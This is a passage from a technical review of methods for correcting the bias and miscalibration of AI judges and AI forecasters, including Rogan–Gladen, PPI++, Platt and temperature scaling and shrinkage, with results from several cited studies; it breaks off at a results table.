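where θ is A's true rate, Δ*q*₁ and Δ*q*₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on A minus those on B, and J is the value for B. In the earlier example, specificity was 0.2 lower on the second model and half of its answers were bad, so the error was 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6, or 17 points. If J had been 0.3, the same difference in specificity would have caused an error of 33 points.

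Switching to PPI++ does not help if the labels still come from another model. Fiedler proved that PPI++ then gives the right answer only if λ equals 1/J, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen. In the example with 50% and 80% good answers, this gives 50 + 18 / 0.6 = 80%. When PPI++ has labels for the judged model itself, λ instead shrinks towards zero as J falls, and the estimate approaches the human average.

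Fiedler simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points, setting the judge's sensitivity equal to its specificity. In one series, J stayed at 0.3 for the first model and rose from 0.3 to 0.6 for the second. The shared Rogan–Gladen correction grew steadily more biased. By the end it was more biased than the raw pass rates, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap less often. In the other series, the two values of J differed by only 0.05 and fell together. The shared correction's intervals missed the true gap too often even at moderate J. Fitting Rogan–Gladen to each model separately removed much of the bias but left the variance high. PPI++ with separate labels stayed close to 95% coverage throughout, though Fiedler describes the conditions as favourable to it.

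### Fiedler's study of four subjects

Fiedler then compared two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on four subjects from MMLU-Pro. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it was accurate and led to the correct answer. The labels came from the benchmark's answer key, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be fair rejections of bad reasoning that reached the right answer.

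A random third of the questions was the labelled set, and the rest were the test set. For the shared correction, Fiedler used labels for Qwen only, treating Qwen as the existing model and Gemma 3 as the new one. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Subject and judge | True | Raw | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
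|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |
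| Law, Gemma 4 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 (−17.7 to +1.1) | +1.0 (−7.6 to +9.6) |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 (−4.6 to +10.8) | +5.5 (−3.9 to +14.8) |

PPI++ came closer to the truth than the shared correction in seven of the eight rows, without using more labels. It also came closer than the raw difference in six, and the raw difference was closer in the other two by luck. In law, for example, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when only 33% and 31% were right, so both pass rates were 39 points too high and the errors happened to cancel in the difference.

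#### Biology

Gemma 3 did better than Qwen in biology, but the shared correction put it 22 to 33 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. Mistral Large had approved the reasoning behind 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Fiedler's formula implies that this gap, along with a small difference in specificity, would lower Gemma 3's estimated accuracy by about 46 points. The actual estimate was 24%, compared with a true accuracy of 77%.

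Gemma 4 also approved 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 98% of Qwen's. Goel and colleagues had found that judges favour models similar to themselves, but here the judge was stricter with the model from its own family, so an evaluator can't safely guess the direction of a judge's bias from the models' families.

Fitting Rogan–Gladen separately to each model, with twice as many labels, avoided a confident wrong answer but gave intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead by 9 to 10 points. Fiedler also ran PPI++ with twice the labels, which narrowed the intervals but did not move the estimates much. Across both label counts, three of the four PPI++ intervals for biology missed the true difference.

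These failures are probably related. J was so low for Gemma 3 that the best weight on Mistral Large's grades was only about 0.08, so the estimate depended almost entirely on the labelled third of the questions. If Gemma 3 did unusually well on that third, every version of PPI++ would share the resulting error. More grades from the judge would not have fixed either method. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows that when a judge treats two systems differently, extra tasks only make the biased conclusion more precise.

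#### Mathematics, and what J can miss

Fiedler proposes checking J for each model, and the difference in J between them, before trusting a correction. Both depended heavily on the subject.

| Subject | Mistral Large on Gemma 3 | Mistral Large on Qwen | Gemma 4 on Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Engineering | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
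| Law | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The check gave a clear warning in biology, where J was close to zero for Gemma 3 and the interval for the difference in J excluded zero with both judges. It gave no warning in mathematics, where J was moderate or better and both intervals included zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead when the models were practically tied. With about 430 labelled questions, the difference in J could be measured only to within 11 to 13 points, and a smaller difference can easily produce a false winner when two models are close.

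The difference in J can also miss a judge's bias toward one model, because it adds the differences in sensitivity and specificity, which can cancel out. If a judge is more lenient with one model, so that its sensitivity is 10 points higher and its specificity 10 points lower for that model, J is the same for both models. If J is 0.5, the shared correction still overrates the favored model by 0.1 / 0.5, or 20 points.

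In engineering, with Mistral Large as judge, the interval for the difference in J between Gemma 3 and Qwen included zero, but specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma 3, with an interval of 7 to 25 points. The shared correction exaggerated Gemma 3's lead by almost 20 points. In mathematics, Mistral Large's sensitivity differed significantly between the models, although J did not. Evaluators should therefore compare the judge's sensitivity and its specificity across models, as well as J.

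### How common the problem is

Fiedler chose subjects and models for a case study, so the results don't show how often a judge's error rates depend on the model being judged. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) gives a rough idea from 90 comparisons, each involving one judge and two AI agents. In 10 of them, the judge's errors differed significantly between the agents in a way that distorted the measured gap. Chance alone would have produced about four such results on average. The typical error in the gap was 4.3 points and the largest was 13.1. Most comparisons showed no clear sign of the problem, though small differences would have been hard to detect.

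A scorer's error rates can also change with the prompt given to the judged model. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested six models on questions about invented cities, films and scientists, using six kinds of prompt. An automatic scorer, which passed unclear cases to an AI judge, marked whether each response made an unsupported claim. The scorer agreed with the reference labels 92% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 7 of 21 acceptable responses under one prompt and 1 of 38 under another. With so few cases, a test across all six prompts could not rule out chance as the cause of the differences.

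A larger comparison, on 300 matched cases, gave firmer evidence. Expressing confidence in the model's knowledge appeared to raise unsupported claims by 9.3 points under the AI judge's grades, but by 2.3 points under the reference labels. For a different comparison, Crayton also tried a separate Rogan–Gladen correction for each prompt. This reduced the apparent effect from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, while the reference labels gave 7.0. The reference labels came from another language model, so these results strictly measure disagreement between AI graders.

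### What evaluators should report

Fiedler ends with a checklist for anyone who publishes results from an AI judge:

1. Say what quantity the figure estimates and whether it is raw or corrected. If it is corrected, name the method.
2. Treat estimating one model's accuracy and comparing two models as different tasks, since a comparison needs stronger evidence about the judge.
3. State how many labels the correction used and whether models share it, and justify any sharing.
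4. Give confidence intervals and explain which sources of randomness they cover. When comparing models, keep their answers to the same question paired.
5. Report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. For a comparison, also report the difference in J, with an interval.
7. If J is low or differs a lot between models, make a weaker claim. Don't pick whichever method gives the most welcome result.

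A declared correction for a judge therefore has to specify both the subject and the judged model. One usable rule is that, in biology, Mistral Large approves 75% of Gemma 3 12B's correct answers and rejects 35% of its wrong ones. Calling Mistral Large too strict in biology would be too general to use, because the same judge approves 99% of Qwen's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones.

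## Experiments: moving a judge's correction to a new domain

An overseer that has learned to correct a judge's scores in mathematics may apply the same correction in law, where it has no labels. This can fail much as sharing one correction between judged models fails when the judge treats the models differently, because a score of 80% may mean something different in law than in mathematics.

Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab tested this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. They had the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B answer 40 questions in each of eight domains: school mathematics, general knowledge, reading comprehension, yes-or-no questions, multi-step reasoning, summaries, code and popular misconceptions. Each of thirteen judges then saw every question with a reference answer and Qwen's answer, and gave the probability that Qwen's answer was right. Eight judges were open models with 1 to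 7 billion parameters, four more had 7 to 9 billion, and the last was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Each transfer used one judge and two domains. The researchers fitted a map on 24 labelled answers in the old domain and tested it on 24 answers in the new one. Eight domains make 56 ordered pairs, so thirteen judges give 728 transfers. The researchers repeated the test with the eight smallest judges on answers from a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, for a total of 1,176 transfers, all specified in advance. They set aside the other 16 answers in each new domain to fit a map there for comparison.

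Afrin and Shihab call a transfer harmful if the map gives a worse Brier score in the new domain than the judge's original scores do. The table shows the 448 transfers with the eight smallest judges on Qwen's answers.

| Map | Where the labels came from | Average Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling | Old domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | Old domain | 0.336 | 33% |
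| Temperature scaling | Old domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers in the new domain | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers in the new domain | 0.243 | 9% |

The largest difference in harm rate, between 34% and 9%, reflects a change in both the map and the source of the labels. With Platt scaling, using labels from the new domain cuts the harm rate from 34% to 12%. With temperature scaling, it cuts the rate only from 13% to 9%, a difference well within the margin of error. An overseer with no labels in a new domain can therefore avoid much of the harm by choosing temperature scaling over Platt scaling.

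The 9% harm rate is also based on only 64 distinct maps, one for each judge and domain, even though there are 448 transfers. This is because a map fitted in the new domain is the same whichever old domain it is compared with. Six of the 64 maps did harm, and the 95% interval for the harm rate is 0% to 24%.

### Why Platt scaling travels badly

Platt scaling's shift depends heavily on how often answers in the old domain are right. In a fifth of the old-domain fits, the slope fell almost to zero, so the map gave nearly every answer the same probability, close to the old domain's accuracy. If that accuracy is 90% and the new domain's is 40%, giving every new-domain answer a probability of 90% results in a Brier score of 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49. Temperature scaling has no shift. If the scores are uninformative in the old domain, it moves them all towards 50%, where the Brier score is 0.25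 in any domain.

Even the best map in the table averaged 0.243, barely better than answering 50% every time. The judges' original scores averaged 0.414, which is far worse. Sixteen labels were enough to moderate unreliable extreme scores, but the judges remained poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.61 both before and after temperature scaling.

A correction from another domain seems to hurt better judges more. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with a Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling from an old domain raised it by 0.018 on average and did harm in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling on 16 new labels lowered it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Platt scaling from an old domain raised its score by 0.052, while Platt scaling on new labels lowered it by the same amount and did no harm in any of the eight domains. Sonnet is the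 only strong judge here, but the larger harm makes sense because a correction for another domain's errors is more likely to damage scores that were already fairly good.

### What the accuracy gap shows

An overseer would like some warning before it moves a correction. The obvious sign is a large difference in accuracy between the two domains, and it does set a minimum on the error. The calibration error, here ECE without bins, can never be smaller than the difference between overall accuracy and the mean corrected score. If the map was right on average in the old domain, it follows that

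calibration error in the new domain ≥ |change in accuracy| − |change in mean corrected score|.

Suppose the judged model is right 80% of the time in the old domain and 50% in the new one. If the corrected scores average 80% in both, the calibration error in the new domain is at least 30 points. If their average falls to 60% in the new domain, the error is at least 10 points. If it falls to 50%, the minimum is zero, so the formula cannot show whether the scores are miscalibrated.

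The true error can be far above the minimum. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a judge that scores half of the answers at 25% and the other half at 75%. In the old domain, both scores match how often the answers are correct, so overall accuracy is 50%. In one new domain, nothing changes. In another, the answers scored 25% are correct 75% of the time, and those scored 75% are correct 25% of the time. Accuracy is still 50% in both new domains, so the gap is zero, but the calibration error is zero in the first and 50 points in the second.

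The gap only weakly predicted how borrowed Platt scaling would change the Brier score. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it dropped to 0.09 on Llama's answers. Measuring the gap with the same labels used to score the outcome would have given a misleading correlation of 0.44. The judge's original Brier score on the 16 labelled answers better predicted how well a corrected judge would do, for both answering models. But both measurements require labels from the new domain, which the overseer could instead use to fit a new temperature.

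Unlabelled answers from the new domain can't replace labelled ones without further assumptions. If a judge gives every new answer the same score, the answers might be right 25% of the time or 75% of the time. The unlabelled data would look identical in both cases, so any fixed correction must be at least 25 percentage points off in one of them.

One such assumption is that similar questions have the same chance of a right answer in both domains. The overseer can then give more weight to old answers that resemble the new ones. This improved the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256 in an artificial test, but with the real domains the score stayed at 0.362. A simple classifier could almost always tell the two domains' questions apart by their words, so there were hardly any similar old answers to favour.

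### A certificate that rarely rejects

Afrin and Shihab turned the minimum error into a formal test. It rejects a map if the calibration error in the new domain must exceed a chosen tolerance, after allowing for chance in the labelled samples. A map that passes may still be poorly calibrated, because the formula gives only a lower limit on the error.

The allowance for chance makes the test weak. It adds up six margins of error, four for the old domain and two for the new one. When six maps are tested together at 95% confidence, each margin is

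√(log(560) / 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of labels in each domain. With 16 labels, one margin is 44 points, so the six total 267 points, and no map could ever fail. With 1,024 labels, they total 33 points. At a tolerance of 10 points, the test then rejects a map only if the observed figures imply an error above 43 points.

The researchers checked the test on artificial populations built from the real scores, where they knew the true errors. The test's lower limit was never above the true error, so its coverage exceeded the guaranteed 95%. But even with 1,024 labels in each domain, it rejected only 13% of the maps that were more than 10 points off, and with 256 it rejected none. The margins come from an inequality that holds for any distribution of scores, so a less cautious test might reject more of them. It would still be hard to beat temperature scaling, which needed only 16 labels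 to improve most of the judges' scores.

### Testing a correction on a new system

A simpler test is possible if the overseer needs only the average grade to be right. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fitted a judge's correction on one AI system and checked whether it held for others. They had five systems respond to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 nano, the cheap judge, scored every response from 0 to 100. GPT-5, about 16 times as expensive, supplied the trusted labels, so the study measures agreement with a stronger model, not with people.

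The correction is an isotonic regression from the judge's score to the trusted label, fitted on a sample of the first system's responses. On that sample, the corrected scores have the same average as the trusted labels. The evaluator applies the correction to every score a new system receives and averages the results. This reduced the typical error in a system's average grade from 8 points to 2. Ordinary 95% intervals around the uncorrected averages never contained the true value, while intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the correction did so about 95% of the time. Rankings improved less. The share of pairs in the right order rose from 90.9% to 91.8%, or to 94.4% when the correction also took account of response length.

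To test whether the map carries over, the evaluator collects some trusted labels for the new system, subtracts the corrected grade from each, and checks whether the average difference is zero. The map passed for a rerun of the first system, for the same model with a different prompt, and for a larger model. It failed for a system instructed to confuse and mislead the user, where the corrected grades were 31 points too high on average. After such a failure, Landesberg and Narayan recommend either fitting a new map or declining to state an absolute grade.

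They suggest 50 to 200 labels per system for this test. If the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, 100 labels are enough to estimate their average to within about 5 points. That would easily reveal a 31-point error but usually miss a 3-point one. The test also can't detect errors that cancel out in the average, such as grades that are too high for long responses and too low for short ones.

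#### Code, where the labels are certain

In a second experiment, five systems solved short programming problems, and unit tests supplied the labels. The judge, GPT-4o mini, estimated the chance that each program would pass. Two systems failed the check. One wrote deliberately faulty code, and the judge's corrected grades for it were 28 points too high. Nearly a third of its programs had scores in a range where the first system had few labeled programs. The other was GPT-4o mini, which overrated its own programs by 6.5 points even after correction.

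The next table covers the two systems that passed. The last column, a comparison that Landesberg and Narayan do not make, gives the standard error of the first system's pass rate, estimated from the labels alone and assuming the programs are independent.

| Labels from the first system | Error with raw judge | Error after correction | Standard error of the labels' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 4.8 points | 3.9 points | 4.7 points |
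| 97 | 4.8 points | 3.3 points | 3.4 points |
| 244 | 4.8 points | 1.9 points | 2.1 points |
| 974 | 4.8 points | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |

The first system passed 87.4% of the tests, and the other two passed 87.2% and 87.4%. An evaluator could therefore have ignored the judge, assumed all three systems were equally good, and done almost as well. The correction did transfer, but the systems' pass rates were so similar that this was an easy test.

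A third experiment varied the mix of outcomes, using 9,999 human preferences between pairs of responses. Response A won 51% of the pairs. When the researchers fitted the isotonic map on a sample where response A won 30%, the estimated win rate was 14 points too low, and when it won 70%, the estimate was 14 points too high. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed within 1 point on average. But when the samples matched, its typical error was 3.2 points, compared with 0.9 for the isotonic map. A map from scores to probabilities is efficient partly because it uses how common good answers were in its labelled sample. For the same reason, it is unsafe to move to a domain where good answers may be more or less common.

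### How few labels are enough

The success with 16 labels seems to conflict with *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), which found rescaling unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated items. The judges in that study graded answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam from 0 to 2 for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. For each criterion, the researchers fitted a straight line from the judge's grades to human ones, then measured how well the rescaled grades correlated with human grades on the remaining items.

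| Human-rated items | Sarvam-M judge | Gemma 3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 0.136 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 40 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| 80 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

With 80 items or fewer, rescaling made both judges worse. With 160, it slightly improved the Sarvam judge but not the Gemma judge. Correlation is a poor measure of recalibration, though. For a single criterion, rescaling with a straight line of positive slope doesn't change the correlation, however much it improves the grades. Correlation over all four criteria can change, because each criterion has its own line.

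Badly estimated slopes probably caused much of the damage. If the true correlation is about 0.14, an estimate from 20 items has a standard error of about 0.23, so roughly a quarter of the fitted lines would slope the wrong way and reverse the judge's ranking. With 160 items, about one in 25 would. Temperature scaling can't reverse the ranking because its single parameter is always positive. Showing the Sarvam judge human-rated examples in its prompt produced a larger gain, raising its correlation to 0.184, but this changes how the judge grades rather than recalibrating its outputs.

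#### Matching the distribution of grades

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, corrected grades by making their overall distribution resemble that of human grades. If *F*_J is the share of the judge's grades at or below a given level, and *F*_H is the same for human grades, the corrected grade is

*g*(*j*) = *F*_H⁻¹(*F*_J(*j*)).

Suppose a judge gives 20% of answers a 3, 40% a 4 and 40% a 5, while people give 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 20% a 4 and 20% a 5. The lowest fifth of the judge's grades are 3s and the lowest fifth of the human grades are 2s, so 3 becomes 2. In the same way, 4 becomes 3, and 5 stays at 5. The match is imperfect because the map treats all of the judge's 5s alike, though people would have graded some of those answers 4.

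The method uses the two distributions but not which answer received which grade. It would produce the same map for a judge whose grades were unrelated to the human ones, so it cannot turn a grade into a reliable probability that an answer is good.

Subasic and colleagues compared 17 methods on five datasets with five-point scales, using four judges. Quantile matching ranked first overall. It lowered the median error from about 0.77 grade points to 0.53 and raised the share of grades that exactly matched the human ones from 42% to 55%. The median rank correlation with human grades, across all methods, was 0.494 both before and after correction.

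They also tested when to stop collecting labels. Stopping at 200 gave an error 5% to 6% above the lowest reached at any point, and stopping at 100 gave one about 9% above it. Five rules for detecting when the error had stopped falling all did worse than these fixed limits. On BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own grading criteria, no method reached the standard that most met elsewhere, regardless of the number of labels. This is consistent with the case for separate corrections by domain, since a single map cannot suit many different criteria. The researchers fitted a new map for each task and did not test whether a map fitted on one task would work on another.

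#### Why the numbers differ

| Study | Labels | What the labels had to do | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrin and Shihab | 16 per domain | Fit one temperature | Lower Brier score than the original |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | At least 40 | Fit a line for each of four criteria | Correlation with human grades |
| Landesberg and Narayan | 50 to 200 per system | Detect an error in the average grade | Unbiased average |
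| Subasic and colleagues | 100 or 200 | Match two distributions of grades | Error close to the lowest reached |

Part of the difference is that fitting a temperature means estimating one number, while fitting four straight lines means estimating eight. The measure of success also matters, because beating a judge that does worse than always answering 50% is much easier than coming within a few percent of the best result available.

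The size of the original error probably matters most. The smallest judges in Afrin and Shihab's study had an ECE of 39 points. If that error were a single bias in one direction, then by the earlier calculation two labels would be enough for a correction to help on average. A bias of 5 points would take about 90. Sixteen labels should therefore not become a general rule, especially for strong judges, whose errors are smaller.

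The choice of labelled items can matter more than their number. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) studied programs that grade how relevant passages are to a search topic. Sixteen human labels per topic raised agreement with human assessors by 0.10 to 0.17 on the study's agreement coefficient, and more than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each relevance grade. Labels for the three passages that a search engine ranked highest changed agreement by at most 0.03.

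The case for starting with a simple map is similar for panels of judges. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) found that reducing the panel's grades to one number often kept most of the useful information. A table with a separate correction for every combination of grades was worthwhile only when there were enough labels to fill its cells.

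## Tests against real events: correcting AI forecasts

Researchers can score forecasts of real events against what happened, which avoids the problem of AI graders that share the target model's mistakes. For example, the US Federal Reserve either cuts interest rates at its next meeting or doesn't, regardless of any model's output. Because forecasts also have dates, researchers can fit a correction to events that had already happened by a given day and test it on later ones, which is how an overseer would have to work in practice.

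Recalibration can improve AI forecasts considerably. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that Platt scaling cut the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.104 to 0.034 and their Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. AUROC stayed at 0.723. The human baseline had a Brier score of 0.061, so recalibration closed only a fifth of the Brier score gap between the model and humans.

Calibration also varies by subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on politics and geopolitics, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 had higher calibration error on entertainment and technology. This is a reason to try a separate correction for each subject, but these corrections still have to outperform a single correction for all subjects on later events.

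### One slope for every subject

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that applies the same correction to every question. It works in four steps:

1. Ten copies of a language model, usually OpenAI's o3, search the news independently, and each gives a probability.
2. A supervisor agent reads their reasoning, identifies disagreements and runs further searches to settle them.
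3. If the supervisor has high confidence in its revised forecast, the system uses that forecast. Otherwise it uses the average of the ten.
4. Platt scaling with a slope of √3, about 1.73, and no shift moves the result away from 50%.

Without a shift, this is temperature scaling with a temperature of 1/√3, or 0.58. It turns 60% into 67%, 80% into 92% and 20% into 8%.

The correction is meant to undo hedging. For example, one question asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The model calculated that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. The correction would raise that forecast to 99.8%.

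Alur and colleagues compared several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public data series. The uncorrected average of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140.

| Correction | Parameter fixed in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on an older set of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
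| Extremization | 0.1085 | | |
| Isotonic regression | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Extremization means pushing probabilities away from 50%. The version here averages the log-odds of the ten forecasts and multiplies the result by √3. Alur and colleagues proved that this is the same as taking a geometric mean of the forecasts and applying Platt scaling with a slope of √3 and no shift. The first two rows therefore differ only in the averaging method.

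The last column is the closest to real use, where future questions may differ from those already resolved. Platt scaling kept about half of its improvement there, while isotonic regression lost nearly all of its own. A slope of √3, fixed in advance, did better than anything fitted on the older questions. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had proposed that value in theoretical work on combining experts' forecasts. The median forecast of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, improved most with a similar slope, 1.72. Some of the underconfidence may therefore come from combining forecasts rather than from something peculiar to AI.

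Using a single slope is risky when calibration varies by domain. Moving 80% to 92% lowers the expected Brier score only if such forecasts come true more than about 86% of the time. In a domain where they come true 80% of the time, the correction adds 0.014 to the expected score. It also worsens any forecast on the wrong side of 50%. AI forecasters do not always hedge, either. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a test in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. A slope of √3 would have made their forecasts even more extreme.

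#### What the supervisor adds

The supervisor improved the Brier score from 0.1140, for the simple average, to 0.1125, about a quarter as much as Platt scaling did. A supervisor that read the ten forecasts but could not search scored 0.1168, worse than the average, because language models tend to give too much weight to outlying opinions, so the benefit evidently came from the new evidence found by searching.

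Alur and colleagues report the same score, 0.1076, for Platt scaling applied to the simple average and for the complete system, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds once Platt scaling is used.

An overseer that recalibrates another AI system is supposed to learn from that system's past errors, but neither the supervisor nor the slope does. The supervisor checks facts for one question at a time, and the designers fixed the slope in advance to avoid overfitting.

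### A shift for each source

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, fitted a correction that varies with the source of the question. The paper appeared in April 2026 and Murphy later revised it. Its forecaster mostly uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which searches the web in up to ten steps and updates a written summary of its beliefs at each one. The system combines five such runs, then applies

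log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* · log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b* + δ_*s*,

where *p* is the combined forecast, *q* the corrected one and δ_*s* an extra shift for source *s*. All nine sources share the slope *a* and the shift *b*. The fitting procedure minimises log loss, a measure that punishes confident mistakes severely, plus a penalty equal to the sum of the squared source shifts. A source with few resolved questions has little influence against the penalty, so its shift stays near zero and it mostly receives the shared correction.

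Murphy found that the forecaster tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database from which the benchmark takes temperature series. Because Gemini had forecast seasonal data poorly, the system used a simple statistical method instead of a language model for the DBnomics questions. This method looks for similar periods in the past. The contrast is therefore between two forecasting methods as well as two domains, which makes it weaker evidence for correcting each domain separately.

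A shift is also poorly suited to correcting overconfidence. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and a source shift of −0.5, an 80% forecast becomes 71%, which is less extreme, but a 20% forecast becomes 13%, which is more extreme. This shift corrects forecasts that tend to be too high. A source whose forecasts are too extreme in both directions needs its own slope, which this formula doesn't provide.

#### Small and uncertain gains

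The April version scored forecasts by their average absolute error, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | No correction | One Platt map | With source shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.0 | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| Single answer without search or tools | 74.7 | 74.5 | 78.2 |

For the full system, the source shifts improved on the single map by only 0.4 points. Murphy attributes the single map's failure in the second row to sources whose questions have almost certain answers, such as whether a vaccine for sepsis will exist by next month. One map for all sources pulled those forecasts too far towards 50%.

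These scores are weak evidence of better calibration, though. If events happen 70% of the time, forecasting 70% gives an average absolute error of 0.42, while forecasting 100% gives 0.30. A correction can therefore improve this score by making forecasts too extreme. The revised version takes the square root of the average Brier score instead, which largely avoids this problem when there are many questions.

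The gains from calibration may also be overstated, because Murphy corrected each forecast using a map fitted to all the others, including forecasts of the same question for other dates. For example, the map used to correct a forecast of the temperature in a week's time may have been fitted to the temperature at the same place a month later. As Murphy acknowledges, this test doesn't show how the correction would perform on new questions.

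Murphy also had a language model combine the runs, much as the AIA Forecaster's supervisor does, and found that the combined forecast did worse than a simple average.

### The competence gate

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, with 4,974 resolved questions from nine sources. Its method, the competence gate, goes beyond recalibration. It starts with an outside forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model and combines it with forecasts from four open language models. In most cases, the AI systems help correct a forecast made by people.

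Suppose a market gives a 70% chance of a rate cut and a language model gives 55%. If the model has a weight of 0.2, the combined forecast is 70 + 0.2 × (55 − 70) = 67%. Combining them helps even if the model is no more accurate than the market, as long as its forecasts differ from the market's in the right direction often enough.

For each new question, the gate uses only outcomes that were available on the forecast date:

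1. Find the weights, adding up to one, that would have given the lowest squared error over all past questions. Weights can be negative.
2. Do the same using only past questions from the new question's source.
3. Average the two sets of weights, giving the source's own weights a share of *n* / (*n* + 50), where *n* is the number of past questions from that source.
4. Combine the forecasts and apply an isotonic map that all sources share.

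#### Shrinking the estimates for small domains

The third step is an example of shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate for one domain towards the estimate for all domains. A source's own weights count for 17% with 10 past questions, 50% with 50, and 95% with 1,000. A new domain starts with the general correction and gradually shifts towards its own as labels accumulate, so there is no need to set a minimum number of labels.

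The same idea can correct an ordinary bias. Suppose the biases of different domains typically differ from the overall bias by τ, and one label has variance σ². If the domain's own estimate gets a share *w*, the expected squared error is

*w*² · σ²/*n* + (1 − *w*)² · τ².

The first term is noise from the domain's labels, and the second is the error from relying on other domains. The best share is

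*w* = *n* / (*n* + σ²/τ²).

At 65% accuracy, σ² is 0.2275. The constant of 50 would be ideal if domains typically differed by about 7 percentage points. The ideal constant would be 10 if they differed by 15 points and about 250 if they differed by 3.

In the law example, suppose the overseer has only 40 labels, which show a bias of 15 points, and the target model has no bias overall. With a shrinkage constant of 50, the overseer would apply 40/90 of the correction, or 6.7 points, and read 80% as 73%. With all 500 labels, it would read 80% as 66%. The shrunken correction is smaller by design than the bias measured from the domain's own labels, so anyone who publishes it should report both numbers.

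Tiwari and colleagues shrink the weights but not the biases. They chose the shrinkage constant, 50, in advance instead of deriving it. The choice made little difference, since the best combination of a constant from 10 to 200 and a change to another setting improved the Brier score by only 0.0001.

#### When separate weights help

Tiwari and colleagues also derived how much separate weights could gain with unlimited data. In the case of one language model, let *A_k* be the average squared difference between its forecast and the outside forecast in source *k*. Let λ_*k* be the model's best weight there, λ the best single weight for all sources, and π_*k* the source's share of questions. The reduction in Brier score from using separate weights is

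Σ π_*k* · *A_k* · (λ_*k* − λ)².

This is because the error within each source is a parabola in the weight, lowest at λ_*k*, and *A_k* sets how steeply it rises on either side.

Suppose two sources are equally common, and in both the model typically differs from the outside forecast by 20 points, so *A_k* is 0.04. If the model's best weight is 0.3 in one source and 0.1 in the other, the best single weight is 0.2. Using separate weights then lowers the Brier score by 0.04 × 0.1² = 0.0004. This gain is small even though the best weight in one source is three times that in the other, and estimation error and the gate's later steps can reduce or cancel it.

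#### Results

| Forecast | Brier score |
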